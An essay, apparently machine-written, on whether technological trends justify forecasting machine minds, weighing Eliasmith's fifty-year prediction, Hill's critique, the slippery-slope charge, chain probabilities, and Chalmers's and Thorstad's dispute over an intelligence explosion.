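# Predicting machine minds from technological trends, and the slippery-slope objection

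## The argument for coming machine minds, and the charge against it

Many predictions that machines will have minds rest on the history of technology rather than on a theory of what a mind is. Their proponents point out that engineers have already reproduced many natural processes, such as flight, and that computing has improved quickly and fairly steadily for decades. They infer that machine minds will follow. Critics reply that past successes do not guarantee this one. Some call the reasoning a slippery slope because it starts from small steps that engineers have taken and ends at a distant outcome that nobody has shown to be within reach.

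The argument that technological trends will lead to machine minds is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary writer who distrusts machines makes it. He grants that machines possess little consciousness now, but notes that a mollusc does not have much either, and that machines have advanced enormously in a few hundred years while animals and plants advance slowly. He therefore finds "no security" in the present state of machines against "the ultimate development of mechanical consciousness". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added that once machines are more intelligent than people, each generation of machines can create a more intelligent one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes this as the basic argument for an explosion of intelligence. Confidence in such forecasts has risen and fallen since. The mathematician David Mumford (2019),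 in *Can an artificial intelligence machine be conscious?*, counted half a dozen cycles of boom and bust in artificial intelligence (AI) in his lifetime.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Engineers have reproduced many natural processes artificially.
2. The technology that bears on minds grows exponentially.
3. So machine minds will exist, perhaps by a date that one can calculate from the growth.

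The replication argument relies on past reproductions of nature. A contributor called mistermack made it in September 2023 on the discussion site Science Forums, in reply to AIkonoklazt (2023), a pseudonymous writer who holds that machine consciousness is impossible. Humans have replicated flight, legs, kidneys and even the Sun, mistermack wrote, "all not identically but to varying degrees", and he or she asked why consciousness should be different. The question has some force as a challenge to the sceptic to name a difference between minds and the things engineers have already copied. Chris Eliasmith, in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), used flight to make the related point that engineers did not need complete knowledge of a natural system before they could build something that works nearly as well.

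The trend argument is that machines will reach some level of ability by some date because a measured quantity has been rising steadily towards that level. Eliasmith held a cautious version of the growth premise. He granted that only some technologies change exponentially, but believed that several of those he discussed were doing so.

The replication argument lists things that engineers have copied, but the list doesn't show when they will copy the next one. The trend argument can give a date, but it projects a quantity such as neurons per chip, and a count of neurons is not a mind. Both arguments therefore need a bridge premise, often left unstated, that links what people have copied or measured to what the conclusion is about.

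Both arguments are also inductive. They reason from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when a baker who has sold out every Saturday expects to sell out next Saturday. In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. An inductive argument lacks that guarantee, and its strength depends on how probable the premises make the conclusion. The trend argument relies on a kind of induction called extrapolation, in which the forecaster infers values outside the observed range by assuming that the pattern inside it continues.

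A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed period, called its doubling time. If it starts at N₀ and its doubling time is d, it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after time t. Eliasmith, a philosopher and brain modeller at the University of Waterloo, assumed that the relevant hardware doubles every eighteen months. When he wrote, Stanford's Neurogrid chip had reached one million simulated neurons. At his rate, that count would grow to two million after eighteen months, four million after three years, and about ten million after five years, because 2^(60/18) is roughly 10. Tenfold growth every five years turns one million into a hundred billion, about the number of neurons in a human brain, in twenty-five years. With a doubling time of three years, the same growth would take fifty years.

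The arithmetic in this example is deductive, and nobody need dispute it. The claim that the doubling will continue for a quarter of a century is inductive, and the predicted date is very sensitive to it. The claim that a hundred billion simulated neurons would amount to anything like a brain is a bridge premise. Eliasmith himself cautioned that biological neurons are computationally more sophisticated than the ones engineers typically simulate.

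### Four conclusions

"Machine minds will exist" is a vague conclusion. It can mean that they are possible in principle, that people will build them eventually, that people will build them by a certain date, or that the machines will be conscious as well as capable. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Machine minds are possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule them out. The replication argument gives some support to the claim that they are possible, as does another Science Forums contributor's observation that consciousness has already emerged once from matter. Growth rates have no bearing on this claim. AIkonoklazt (2022), in *Artificial Consciousness Is Impossible*, argues that a program only manipulates symbols, which have meaning only for the people who write and read them. He answers the objection that everything gets invented eventually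 by saying that machines will still run on code, however far into the future one looks. His argument may well be wrong, but faster technological growth would not refute it. *Artificial Consciousness* (2023), a position paper, instead rejects the idea of machine minds based on what biologists know about the brain's evolution and its constantly adapting circuits.

Even if machine minds are possible, the claim that people will eventually build them requires reasons to think that they will keep trying, that they can afford it, and that the problem is not too hard for them. In his essay, for example, Eliasmith thought it likely that large brain simulations on conventional digital computers would run into a power barrier, so that in fifty years they would be achievable but too expensive. He also made his forecast conditional on society and governments allowing the work to continue.

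Predicting when machine minds will arrive also requires a rate of progress, a distance still to cover, and some reason to expect the rate to hold over that distance. Eliasmith cited the writer Vernor Vinge, who put the "singularity" at 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put it at 2045. The singularity is the point at which machines begin to design their successors better than people can. Eliasmith doubted that there would be such a sharp point, and his own fifty-year horizon runs to about 2065.

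Consciousness is a separate question from capability. Capability is what a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, asks whether AI systems could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious". Mumford likewise treats human-level intelligence and consciousness as two forecasts, the second going further than the first. AIkonoklazt allows that a machine might perform every task perfectly and have no experience at all. If that is conceivable, performance alone cannot settle whether a machine is conscious, and a forecaster who predicts conscious machines also needs some theory of which systems have experiences.

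The first three claims build on one another. Predicting when machine minds will come assumes that they will come, which in turn assumes that they are possible. A proof that they are impossible would therefore refute all three claims, whereas a failed date refutes only the claim about timing. A debater can easily exploit this by announcing a date and then, under pressure, defending only the possibility. Consciousness is a separate issue, because one can ask of both conscious machines and capable ones whether they are possible, whether they will come and when. In the rest of this section, "machine mind" means a system with human-level capability, unless the text mentions consciousness.

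### Eliasmith's forecast

Eliasmith's essay is a useful test case because he gave a period for his prediction and explained how he arrived at it. He predicted that within fifty years people would build convincing artificial minds with human-level intelligence and physical ability. He declined to define a mind, but expected people to recognise one partly by its behaviour, partly by theory and partly by its similarity to minds they already know. His prediction is mostly about capability, but he also guessed how opinion about consciousness would change. Once people could question such an agent at length and knew completely how it worked, he thought, it would seem odd to them to insist that nobody could explain its experience.

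Eliasmith knew that such forecasts had a poor record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, declared that thinking machines already existed and predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write beautiful music. Chess took longer, and Eliasmith saw no computer that could compose like Debussy. He considered whether the field was just starting another upswing in a thirty-year cycle of excitement and disappointment, but argued that three things had changed.

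One change was in method. Researchers were building models of millions of simulated neurons, and his own laboratory's model, Spaun, could perform eight perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks. Another was in hardware, especially neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons and use far less power than ordinary processors. Some projects expected to run billions of neurons in real time within three or four years, though the IBM and Qualcomm designs he described existed only as simulations. The last was in investment. The European Union had put a billion euros into the Human Brain Project, the United States had begun a programme of similar size, and Google had bought eight robotics and AI companies in about two months.

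His case for the theory is itself an induction from a few episodes in the history of AI. Critics had correctly predicted that symbolic AI, which worked with explicit rules, would fail at perception, and that early neural networks would fail at planning and grammar. Critics of statistical learning were saying in his day that huge amounts of data would not be enough, and he thought they were probably right. But researchers were now combining the insights of all these schools, and he found it "less and less obvious what might be missing". The same history can also support a more pessimistic conclusion, because each school lacked something important when its supporters were most confident. Not seeing what is missing is therefore weak evidence that the combined approach is complete.

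Eliasmith called his predictions "likely wrong" and said that perhaps the most fragile part of the forecast was that hard problems of algorithm and integration would be solved. The exponential trends in his essay concern quantities such as neurons per chip and the number of neurons that scientists can record from at once, but he gave no doubling time for progress on algorithms.

### Hill's reconstruction

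The philosopher Daniela Hill wrote a commentary, *Future Games* (2015), for the same collection. She accepted that Eliasmith may not have meant to give a formal argument, but thought it instructive to treat his essay as one because this would reveal his assumptions.

- T: we have developed sophisticated technological equipment.
- B: we have developed biologically inspired hardware.
- M: we can build brain-like models and implement them in artificial cognitive agents.

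(In her prose B is closer to an understanding of how the brain works. The logic is the same either way.) With an arrow for "if … then", the argument runs:

- not (T → M)
- M → (T and B)
- therefore (T and B) → M

The argument is that technology alone does not suffice for brain-like agents, that wherever there are such agents there are both the technology and the biology, and that the two together therefore suffice.

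The form is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. This happens if T and B are true and M is false, meaning that engineers have the equipment and the brain-inspired hardware but still cannot build the agents. Then "not (T → M)" is true, because T is true without M. "M → (T and B)" is also true, because elementary logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. But "(T and B) → M" is false, because T and B are true and M is not. An argument about fire makes the same mistake: fuel alone does not make a fire, and every fire has fuel and oxygen, so fuel and oxygen together make a fire. Dry logs stacked in the open air have both, but they do not burn without a spark. Hill's two premises do not rule out that artificial minds also need something beyond the equipment and the hardware.

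Hill argues that Eliasmith, on an incautious reading, confuses necessary with sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one without which the thing cannot occur, and a sufficient condition is one that brings it about. The premise "M → (T and B)" makes technology and biology necessary, while the conclusion makes them sufficient. Likewise, she argues that research needs money but that a large budget does not guarantee a relevant discovery. Above all, she thinks the argument lacks a theoretical criterion for having a mind, a demand that belongs with the later discussion of test scores.

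She also calls the argument a *petitio principii*, or circular argument, because its conclusion is identical with one of its implicit premises. This does not quite fit the argument as she wrote it. A circular argument is always deductively valid, because if the conclusion is among the premises, the premises cannot be true and the conclusion false. Hill's three-line argument is invalid, so it cannot be circular as it stands. Her charge makes the most sense as an objection to the obvious repair, which is to add the unstated premise that technology and biology are jointly sufficient. The argument is then valid, but it proves nothing to anyone who doubted the conclusion.

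### Eliasmith's reply, and the inductive reading

Eliasmith replied in *Mind Games* (2015). He pointed out that the reconstruction is a non sequitur rather than a circular argument, though he added that the two fallacies are equally embarrassing. For anyone who wanted a deductive version, he offered a simple *modus ponens*: If we have a good theory and the technology to implement it, we can build an agent with a mind. We have a good and improving theory, and within fifty years we will have the technology. Therefore, within fifty years we will be able to build such an agent.

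This argument is valid, but its opening premise is very close to the conclusion that Hill had contested. Making the disputed claim a premise is an improvement, because Eliasmith must now support it with evidence, and he said that most of his essay does support the premises. How well it does so depends on what "a good theory" means. If it means a theory complete enough to tell engineers how to build a mind, then the conditional is nearly trivial, and the hard part is showing that we have such a theory or soon will. If it means a theory about as good as the one available in 2015, then we can easily agree that we have it, but it is hard to be sure that it is enough. Most of the evidence about chips and funding concerns whether the technology will arrive, and much less of it concerns whether theory and technology together would be enough.

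Eliasmith's main answer, however, was that this kind of logical analysis is the wrong tool for his essay. He had offered considerations that make the conclusion likely, given the state of the field and the changes he expected. He compared them to inferences to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence, and conceded that all of these are "technically" fallacious. He conceded too much to his critic, because they are fallacious only by the standard of deduction, which weather forecasts also fail to meet.

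He seems right about this, and it changes what a critic has to do. Showing that the conclusion might be false even if the premises are true shows only that the argument is inductive. A critic needs to assess how strong the argument is, which depends on how probable the premises are and how probable they make the conclusion. In a made-up example, one person gives an 80% chance to the theory and the technology arriving within fifty years, and an 80% chance to a mind being buildable if they do. That person should give the conclusion at least a 64% chance. A second person who agrees about the arrival but gives only 10% to the second claim should give the conclusion 8%, plus whatever chance they give to minds arriving by some other route. The two could agree completely about chips and budgets and still disagree about the bridge premise, so more data on hardware would do little to settle their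 dispute.

### The slippery-slope charge

The charge is that the argument moves from small steps engineers have already taken, through many further steps, to a distant outcome. Nothing guarantees those further steps, so the early ones give little reason to expect the outcome.

The kind of argument that draws the slippery-slope objection is easy to find in informal debate. In the Science Forums thread, mistermack saw no reason why people could not one day construct a machine more conscious than a nematode worm, and argued that they could then improve it repeatedly, eventually to our own level and beyond. AIkonoklazt objected that consciousness is an attribute, not an ability, so nobody gets better at it. If he is right, the argument fails at the first improvement, because there is no scale along which to improve the worm-like machine. Even if he is wrong, each improvement still needs its own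 support. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a University of Arizona textbook chapter, explains that a chain of consequences is fallacious when it jumps from a minor premise to a major conclusion without sufficient evidence or reasoning, not merely because it is long.

Hill does not use the label "slippery slope", and the charge seems to be made under that name mainly in informal discussion. People who argue against machine minds can face it too. On the blog of the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022), one reader suggested expanding an argument against machine minds into ten thousand steps, from the claim that an accurate simulation of mould would not be alive up to the same claim about a simulated human. Another reader called the result a "monstrosity of a slippery slope".

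The published objections closest to the slippery-slope charge have other names. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote of a "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating an early success in AI as a first step towards a mind, like treating a monkey's climb up a tree as a first step towards the moon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) directly attacks the growth premise. The hypothesis holds that AI systems which improve themselves will, within a short time, surpass ordinary human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Thorstad argues that it "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". His objection is narrower than the slippery-slope charge and easier to test, because it identifies the premise that needs better evidence.

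## When a chain of steps is a slippery-slope fallacy

Thorstad objects to one premise, whereas the slippery-slope charge concerns a whole chain of steps. Whether a chain is fallacious depends on how each step is connected to the next, and slippery slopes differ a good deal in how their steps are connected. Length alone does not make a chain fallacious, since people rely on long chains whenever they build a bridge or train a surgeon.

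### Kinds of slope

Scholars do not agree on a definition of the slippery-slope argument. Stancu (2026) reports in *Where do slippery slopes live* that Eric Lode thought any definition broad enough to cover current usage would be too broad to pick out a distinctive form of argument. Others have kept trying to define it. In 1992 Douglas Walton distinguished four types: slopes that rely on causes, slopes that rely on precedents, slopes that rely on vague concepts, and slopes that combine all three.

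In a causal slope, each event helps cause the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives the example of a town that has a police department. The town may give its officers guns, some officers may then prove willing to kill innocent people, and the country may eventually become a police state. Volokh says that each of these things has happened somewhere, yet people accept police departments because the first step is often a risk they need to take.

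In a precedent slope, one decision makes it harder to refuse the next. If a court lets the government ban ideas that most people hate, it may struggle to explain why the government cannot ban ideas that most people cherish. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman stress that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification, so people can slide from one justification to another as well as from one action to another.

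A vague-boundary slope relies on a concept without a sharp boundary. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, and losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so it seems he will not be bald even after losing them all. The conclusion is clearly false, but philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. The ten-thousand-step argument on Pruss's blog has this form, as do thought experiments in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time.

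The causal slope matters most for forecasting machine minds, meaning systems with human-level capability. A judge may feel bound by precedent to treat a new case like an old one, but precedent does not affect whether a new machine works. It affects only what people will permit or pay for. Vagueness affects how people will describe the result. If there is no sharp line between machines without minds and machines with them, perhaps no single improvement will be decisive, but it does not follow that engineers can make all the improvements.

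Even a causal slope can work in several ways. Volokh considers the claim that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation, and finds six ways in which it might:

- Registration may lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege rather than a right.
- People may ignore it as a small change, and then ignore the next small change too.
- It may give supporters of gun control political momentum.
- It may discourage people from buying guns, which leaves fewer owners to vote against confiscation.
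- It may make confiscation cheaper, because the government will know which houses to search.
- It may give the police the legal grounds they need to search those houses.

Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible in this case. He adds that registration might make confiscation less likely, for instance by energising gun-rights groups. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh concedes that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the later one would have happened anyway.

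The mechanism by which one step makes the next easier has the clearest counterpart in technology. A register of owners makes confiscation easier, and a working compiler makes the next program easier to write. Someone who forecasts machine minds can appeal to effects like this, but has to say which ones operate at which step, because "technology builds on itself" is as vague as "slippery slope".

### Warnings and forecasts

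Someone making the classic slippery-slope argument opposes a first step, A, because it may lead to a bad outcome, B. Volokh breaks the decision into three questions: how much one likes A, how much one dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead other people to support B. Someone who merely predicts machine minds need not judge whether A or B is good. For example, the contributor to Science Forums who wanted to improve a worm-like machine until it reached our own level did not oppose the first step.

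Some of the usual complaints about slippery-slope arguments therefore do not apply to forecasts. Critics say, for example, that people who use these arguments reject a sound decision now because they are afraid of having to draw a sound distinction later, but a forecaster is not rejecting anything. On a narrow definition, a forecast of machine minds is not a slippery-slope argument. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) applies the term only where people fear that a first step will change attitudes to the outcome. Opposing legal cannabis because people might then come to accept legal cocaine fits this definition, while opposing it because smoking damages the lungs is an ordinary argument from consequences.

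The remaining question is how likely the first step is to lead to the last, and a forecaster needs stronger evidence of this than someone who only opposes the first step. Volokh's definition requires only that A materially increase the probability of B. Suppose A raises it from 1% to 5%. If B is terrible, that may be a good reason to oppose A. But people who predict B on evidence of this strength will be wrong 95% of the time.

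Warnings and forecasts are easy to confuse because the same writer often makes both. Chalmers argues that there will be superintelligent machines, and also that we should think about how to influence an intelligence explosion if there is even a small chance of one. The advice may be sound even if the prediction is not, and showing that the advice is sound does not support the prediction.

### What makes a slope persuasive

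Experiments suggest that people judge slippery-slope arguments partly by how probable and how bad the outcome is. For a 2006 paper, Corner and colleagues asked sixty psychology students at Cardiff University to read four short scenarios, each ending in a slippery-slope argument. The topics were identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, voluntary euthanasia, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The students rated each argument from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing).

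The researchers described either a probable or an improbable mechanism leading to an outcome that was either very bad or only moderately bad. In one version of the euthanasia scenario, doctors warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write, and the feared outcome was "medical murder". In a milder version, the feared outcome was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. Each student saw all four combinations, each with a different topic.

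Both factors clearly affected the ratings, which were highest when the mechanism was probable and the outcome very bad, and lowest when the mechanism was improbable and the outcome only moderately bad. The two mixed combinations did not differ significantly. Corner and colleagues point out that this pattern broadly fits Bayesian decision theory, under which people should weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. They conclude that slippery-slope arguments are not all weak.

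Their other experiment tested one mechanism, the stretching of a category. Another sixty students read about a fictional dispute in Finland over which places deserved protection for their natural beauty. A place qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. The researchers told some students that a place with 194 species had qualified, and told others that the place had 218. They then asked both groups whether another place, with 179 species, should qualify. Eleven of the fifteen students who had read about 194 species said yes, compared with none of the fifteen who had read about 218.

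The remaining thirty students judged the slippery-slope argument that protecting the place with 194 or 218 species would lead to protecting the one with 179. They found it more convincing when the number was 194, rating it 4 on average, compared with 2.6 for 218. So a borderline example made students more willing both to extend the category themselves and to believe that others would.

In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011), the same researchers confirmed that slippery-slope arguments are stronger when their outcomes are more probable. They also found that an argument seems stronger when the two ends of the slope are similar, because people are more likely to put them in the same category. In a final, correlational experiment, people's confidence in their own classifications predicted how strong they found the argument, and this relationship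 depended on how similar the two ends were.

*And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) cites earlier work in which people's judgements of slippery-slope arguments also depended on who made them. Its own fifteen studies included samples from four countries and an analysis of language on Reddit. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*, conservatives accepted such arguments more readily, largely because they relied more on intuition.

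Corner and colleagues' 2006 experiments used small groups of students at one university and did not test predictions about technology, but they still suggest a reason for caution. Category stretching is a real mechanism when the outcome depends on how people classify things, but it cannot make a machine more capable. It could well lead people to call a machine a mind because they had already used the word for a slightly simpler one, and Eliasmith expected opinion about machine experience to shift as people got to know such agents. If the resemblance between one machine and the next also makes a forecast feel convincing, that feeling is poor evidence that engineers will get from one to the other.

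### The probability of a chain

A better guide is the probability of the chain itself. If S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are its steps, then the probability that all of them happen is

P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | all the earlier steps),

where the vertical bar means "given". If the steps are independent, so that the success of one has no bearing on the others, each conditional probability equals the plain probability of that step. Ten independent steps with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Twenty give about 0.12. The slippery-slope charge is at its most convincing here, because a person who finds every step very likely may not notice that the whole chain will probably fail.

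The steps of a technological forecast are seldom independent, however. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world is favourable, in the sense that some common cause makes every step 0.99 likely. In the remaining 20% of cases, every step is only 0.54 likely. Each step considered by itself still has a probability of 0.9, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9. But the probability of the whole chain is

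0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.72,

which is more than twice as high as before. The reason is that each success is evidence that the world is favourable. After one success, the probability of the next step rises from 0.90 to about 0.94. After two successes it is about 0.96, and after four it is about 0.98. Multiplying 0.9 by itself ten times is a mistake here because it treats someone who has seen nine successes as if they had learned nothing.

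Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that one can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People who do this tend to forget that success at one stage is evidence about the later ones, to avoid giving any stage a probability close to 1, and to overlook other routes to the same outcome. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which divided the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, or about a 2% chance of winning. Trump won the nomination. A single result cannot show that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is clearly stronger than a doubter would have thought at the start.

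Yudkowsky's point is a good reply to a critic who just counts steps and multiplies, but it does not show that any particular chain is probable. The figure of 0.72 depends on assuming an 80% chance that the world is favourable, which a sceptic can dispute.

Dependence can also lead a forecaster to overestimate the probability of a chain. Suppose the easy steps come first, so that the ten conditional probabilities are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and so on down to 0.80. The first four average 0.95, and someone who assumed the other six would be like them would give the whole chain a probability of about 0.60. The correct probability is about 0.31. Early successes are therefore strong evidence that later steps will succeed only if the conditions that produced them will last.

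### Chalmers's chain from human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is a good test case because he wrote out its steps. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one that surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that.

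Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines will not want to continue or will stop others from doing so. His conclusion is therefore weaker than an unconditional forecast, which would also need an estimate of the probability that no defeater occurs.

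His step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. But he argues that if people create AI with a learning algorithm, they will probably be able to improve the algorithm and extend the training.

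The step from AI+ to AI++ is itself a chain. Chalmers lets AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator. AI₁ is better than AI₀ at designing machines, so it can design an AI₂ significantly more intelligent than itself, and AI₂ can design an AI₃. If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁. This premise covers every generation, so if enough significant increases add up to superintelligence, the conclusion follows by mathematical induction.

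The general premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers mentions as a possible threshold for AI++. These generations are not independent steps, because every one is likely to succeed if the thesis is true, while the chain may stall early if it is false. The probability of the chain is therefore close to the probability that the thesis holds for as long as Chalmers needs it to. A critic who treated the generations as 49 independent steps, each with a probability of 0.9, would give the chain a chance of about 0.6%, a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy.

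The first few generations would reveal little about whether intelligence will level off. Chalmers describes a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The gains might also shrink more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n. Intelligence then has no ceiling, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. Both sequences begin with gains of 10% and 5%, so an observer who had seen only those two gains could not tell which sequence would follow.

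Chalmers supports the thesis briefly, by observing that relatively small differences in design capacity seem to make a large difference to what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very early history of computing, when researchers had probably not yet used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such machines. The first objection is more damaging, because Chalmers could answer the second by restating the thesis in terms of design capacity alone, but he would still have only one early observation to support a claim about dozens of generations.

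### Whether improvement can keep pace

Thorstad also offers reasons to think the thesis will fail. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. In the semiconductor industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that having machines do the research would not remove this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

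Another of his reasons is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. At least for chess and Go, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because their ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points on the usual chess scale multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. We need a reason to prefer one scale before we can say whether intelligence is growing in proportion to something else.

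The dispute is clearer in a formula that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort required for the next unit of improvement. Suppose optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence, I, because the machines do the designing. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, as Bostrom assumed, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear.

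Bostrom supported falling recalcitrance by supposing that systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad shows that the history of chips does not fit this. Transistor counts increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The industry also needed far more labour and capital to keep the doublings going, so the effort was not constant.

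The best reply starts from the same history. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades, even as research productivity fell, because the industry increased its research effort fast enough to compensate. Rapid growth is therefore possible despite diminishing returns. AI systems that can do research might increase the effort in a similar way, since people can copy them and run them faster. In the formula, growth stays exponential if effort rises faster than recalcitrance by one power of I, for example if effort grows as I² and recalcitrance as I. But the money and workers for chip research came from a growing world economy, whereas in an intelligence explosion the machines' own improvement has to supply most of the extra effort. We can't tell from Turing's achievements or the figures for new drugs whether it would supply enough.

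Chalmers has two further replies. He can restrict the thesis to one type of system and a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. He also argues that a large speed increase could produce some of the effects of an explosion even if the gains in intelligence diminish. If each generation takes two years of work at human speed and doubles the speed of its successor, successive generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits rule out the infinite version.

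The bottlenecks Thorstad describes would limit the speed-up long before physics did. If engineers can accelerate nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, perhaps because people still have to build factories and power stations, they can never make the whole more than ten times faster. A two-year generation would then always take at least ten weeks. At that rate, the 49 generations in the earlier example would take just under ten years. This is far too slow for the explosion within days or hours that some writers expect, but well within the decades that Chalmers allowed. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden explosion than against Chalmers's version, provided the gains do not shrink.

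Thorstad has the stronger argument about the burden of proof, because Chalmers offers very little evidence for his claim about a long series of improvements. But Thorstad's case is strongest against long chains. He allows that diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. Someone who predicts only human-level machines does not need the proportionality thesis and can accept most of Thorstad's argument.

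### A test for chains

A forecaster can answer the slippery-slope charge by naming a mechanism for each step, giving evidence that the mechanism still works further along the chain, and leaving no step unexamined. Every step needs examining because a chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. If nine steps each have a conditional probability of 0.99 and an overlooked tenth has 0.1, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.09.

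The worm argument on Science Forums fails because it lacks a mechanism. Its author said that people would improve the machine repeatedly, but not what they would change or why the change would make the machine more conscious. Volokh's argument that registration could lead to confiscation is stronger because it includes a mechanism, which is that a list of owners would make searches cheaper. One can check whether the list is accurate and whether owners have complied, but would still have to ask whether enough voters would want confiscation if it cost less.

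Chalmers names a mechanism at every stage and lists obstacles that many of his critics might have missed. He also considers whether a growing ability to design machines would bring other abilities with it, such as solving scientific or social problems. So it would be unfair to call his argument a slippery-slope fallacy. Its weakness is a lack of evidence that the mechanism keeps working from AI+ to AI++. To get that evidence, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of systems, how much each generation adds to research on the next and how much harder the next improvement is.

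His first premise, that there will be human-level AI, needs a different kind of support. He argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments depend on whether people can reproduce what nature has already made, and depend little on growth rates.

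## From reproducing natural processes to reproducing minds

Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, depends on whether people can reproduce what nature has already made. The replication argument supports the premise with past examples of copying nature, such as flight and artificial kidneys. This is an inference from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. If people have copied most of the natural processes they tried to copy, they will probably manage to copy minds too, unless minds differ from the other cases in a relevant way.

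### Six attempts to copy nature

The starting dates in this table are one reasonable choice among several.

| Natural process | What people copied | How long it took | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | The output: staying in the air under control | 104 years, from George Cayley's fixed-wing design (1799) to the Wright brothers (1903) | Success |
| Nitrogen fixation | The output: ammonia made from nitrogen in the air | 25 years, from the evidence that bacteria in legume roots do it (1888) to the first factory (1913) | Success |
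| The heart | The output: pumping blood | 69 years so far, since a dog lived for about 90 minutes on an artificial heart (1957) | Partial: mainly a stopgap before a transplant |
| Photosynthesis | Part of the process: splitting water with light | 54 years so far, since Fujishima and Honda's experiment (1972) | Partial: laboratory devices, but no cheap fuel |
| A living cell | The whole process, but starting from a living cell | 21 years, from the sequencing of a very small bacterial genome (1995) to a cell with a minimal synthetic one (2016) | Partial |
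| The Sun | The output: energy from nuclear fusion | More than 70 years so far, since research on controlled fusion began | No power station |

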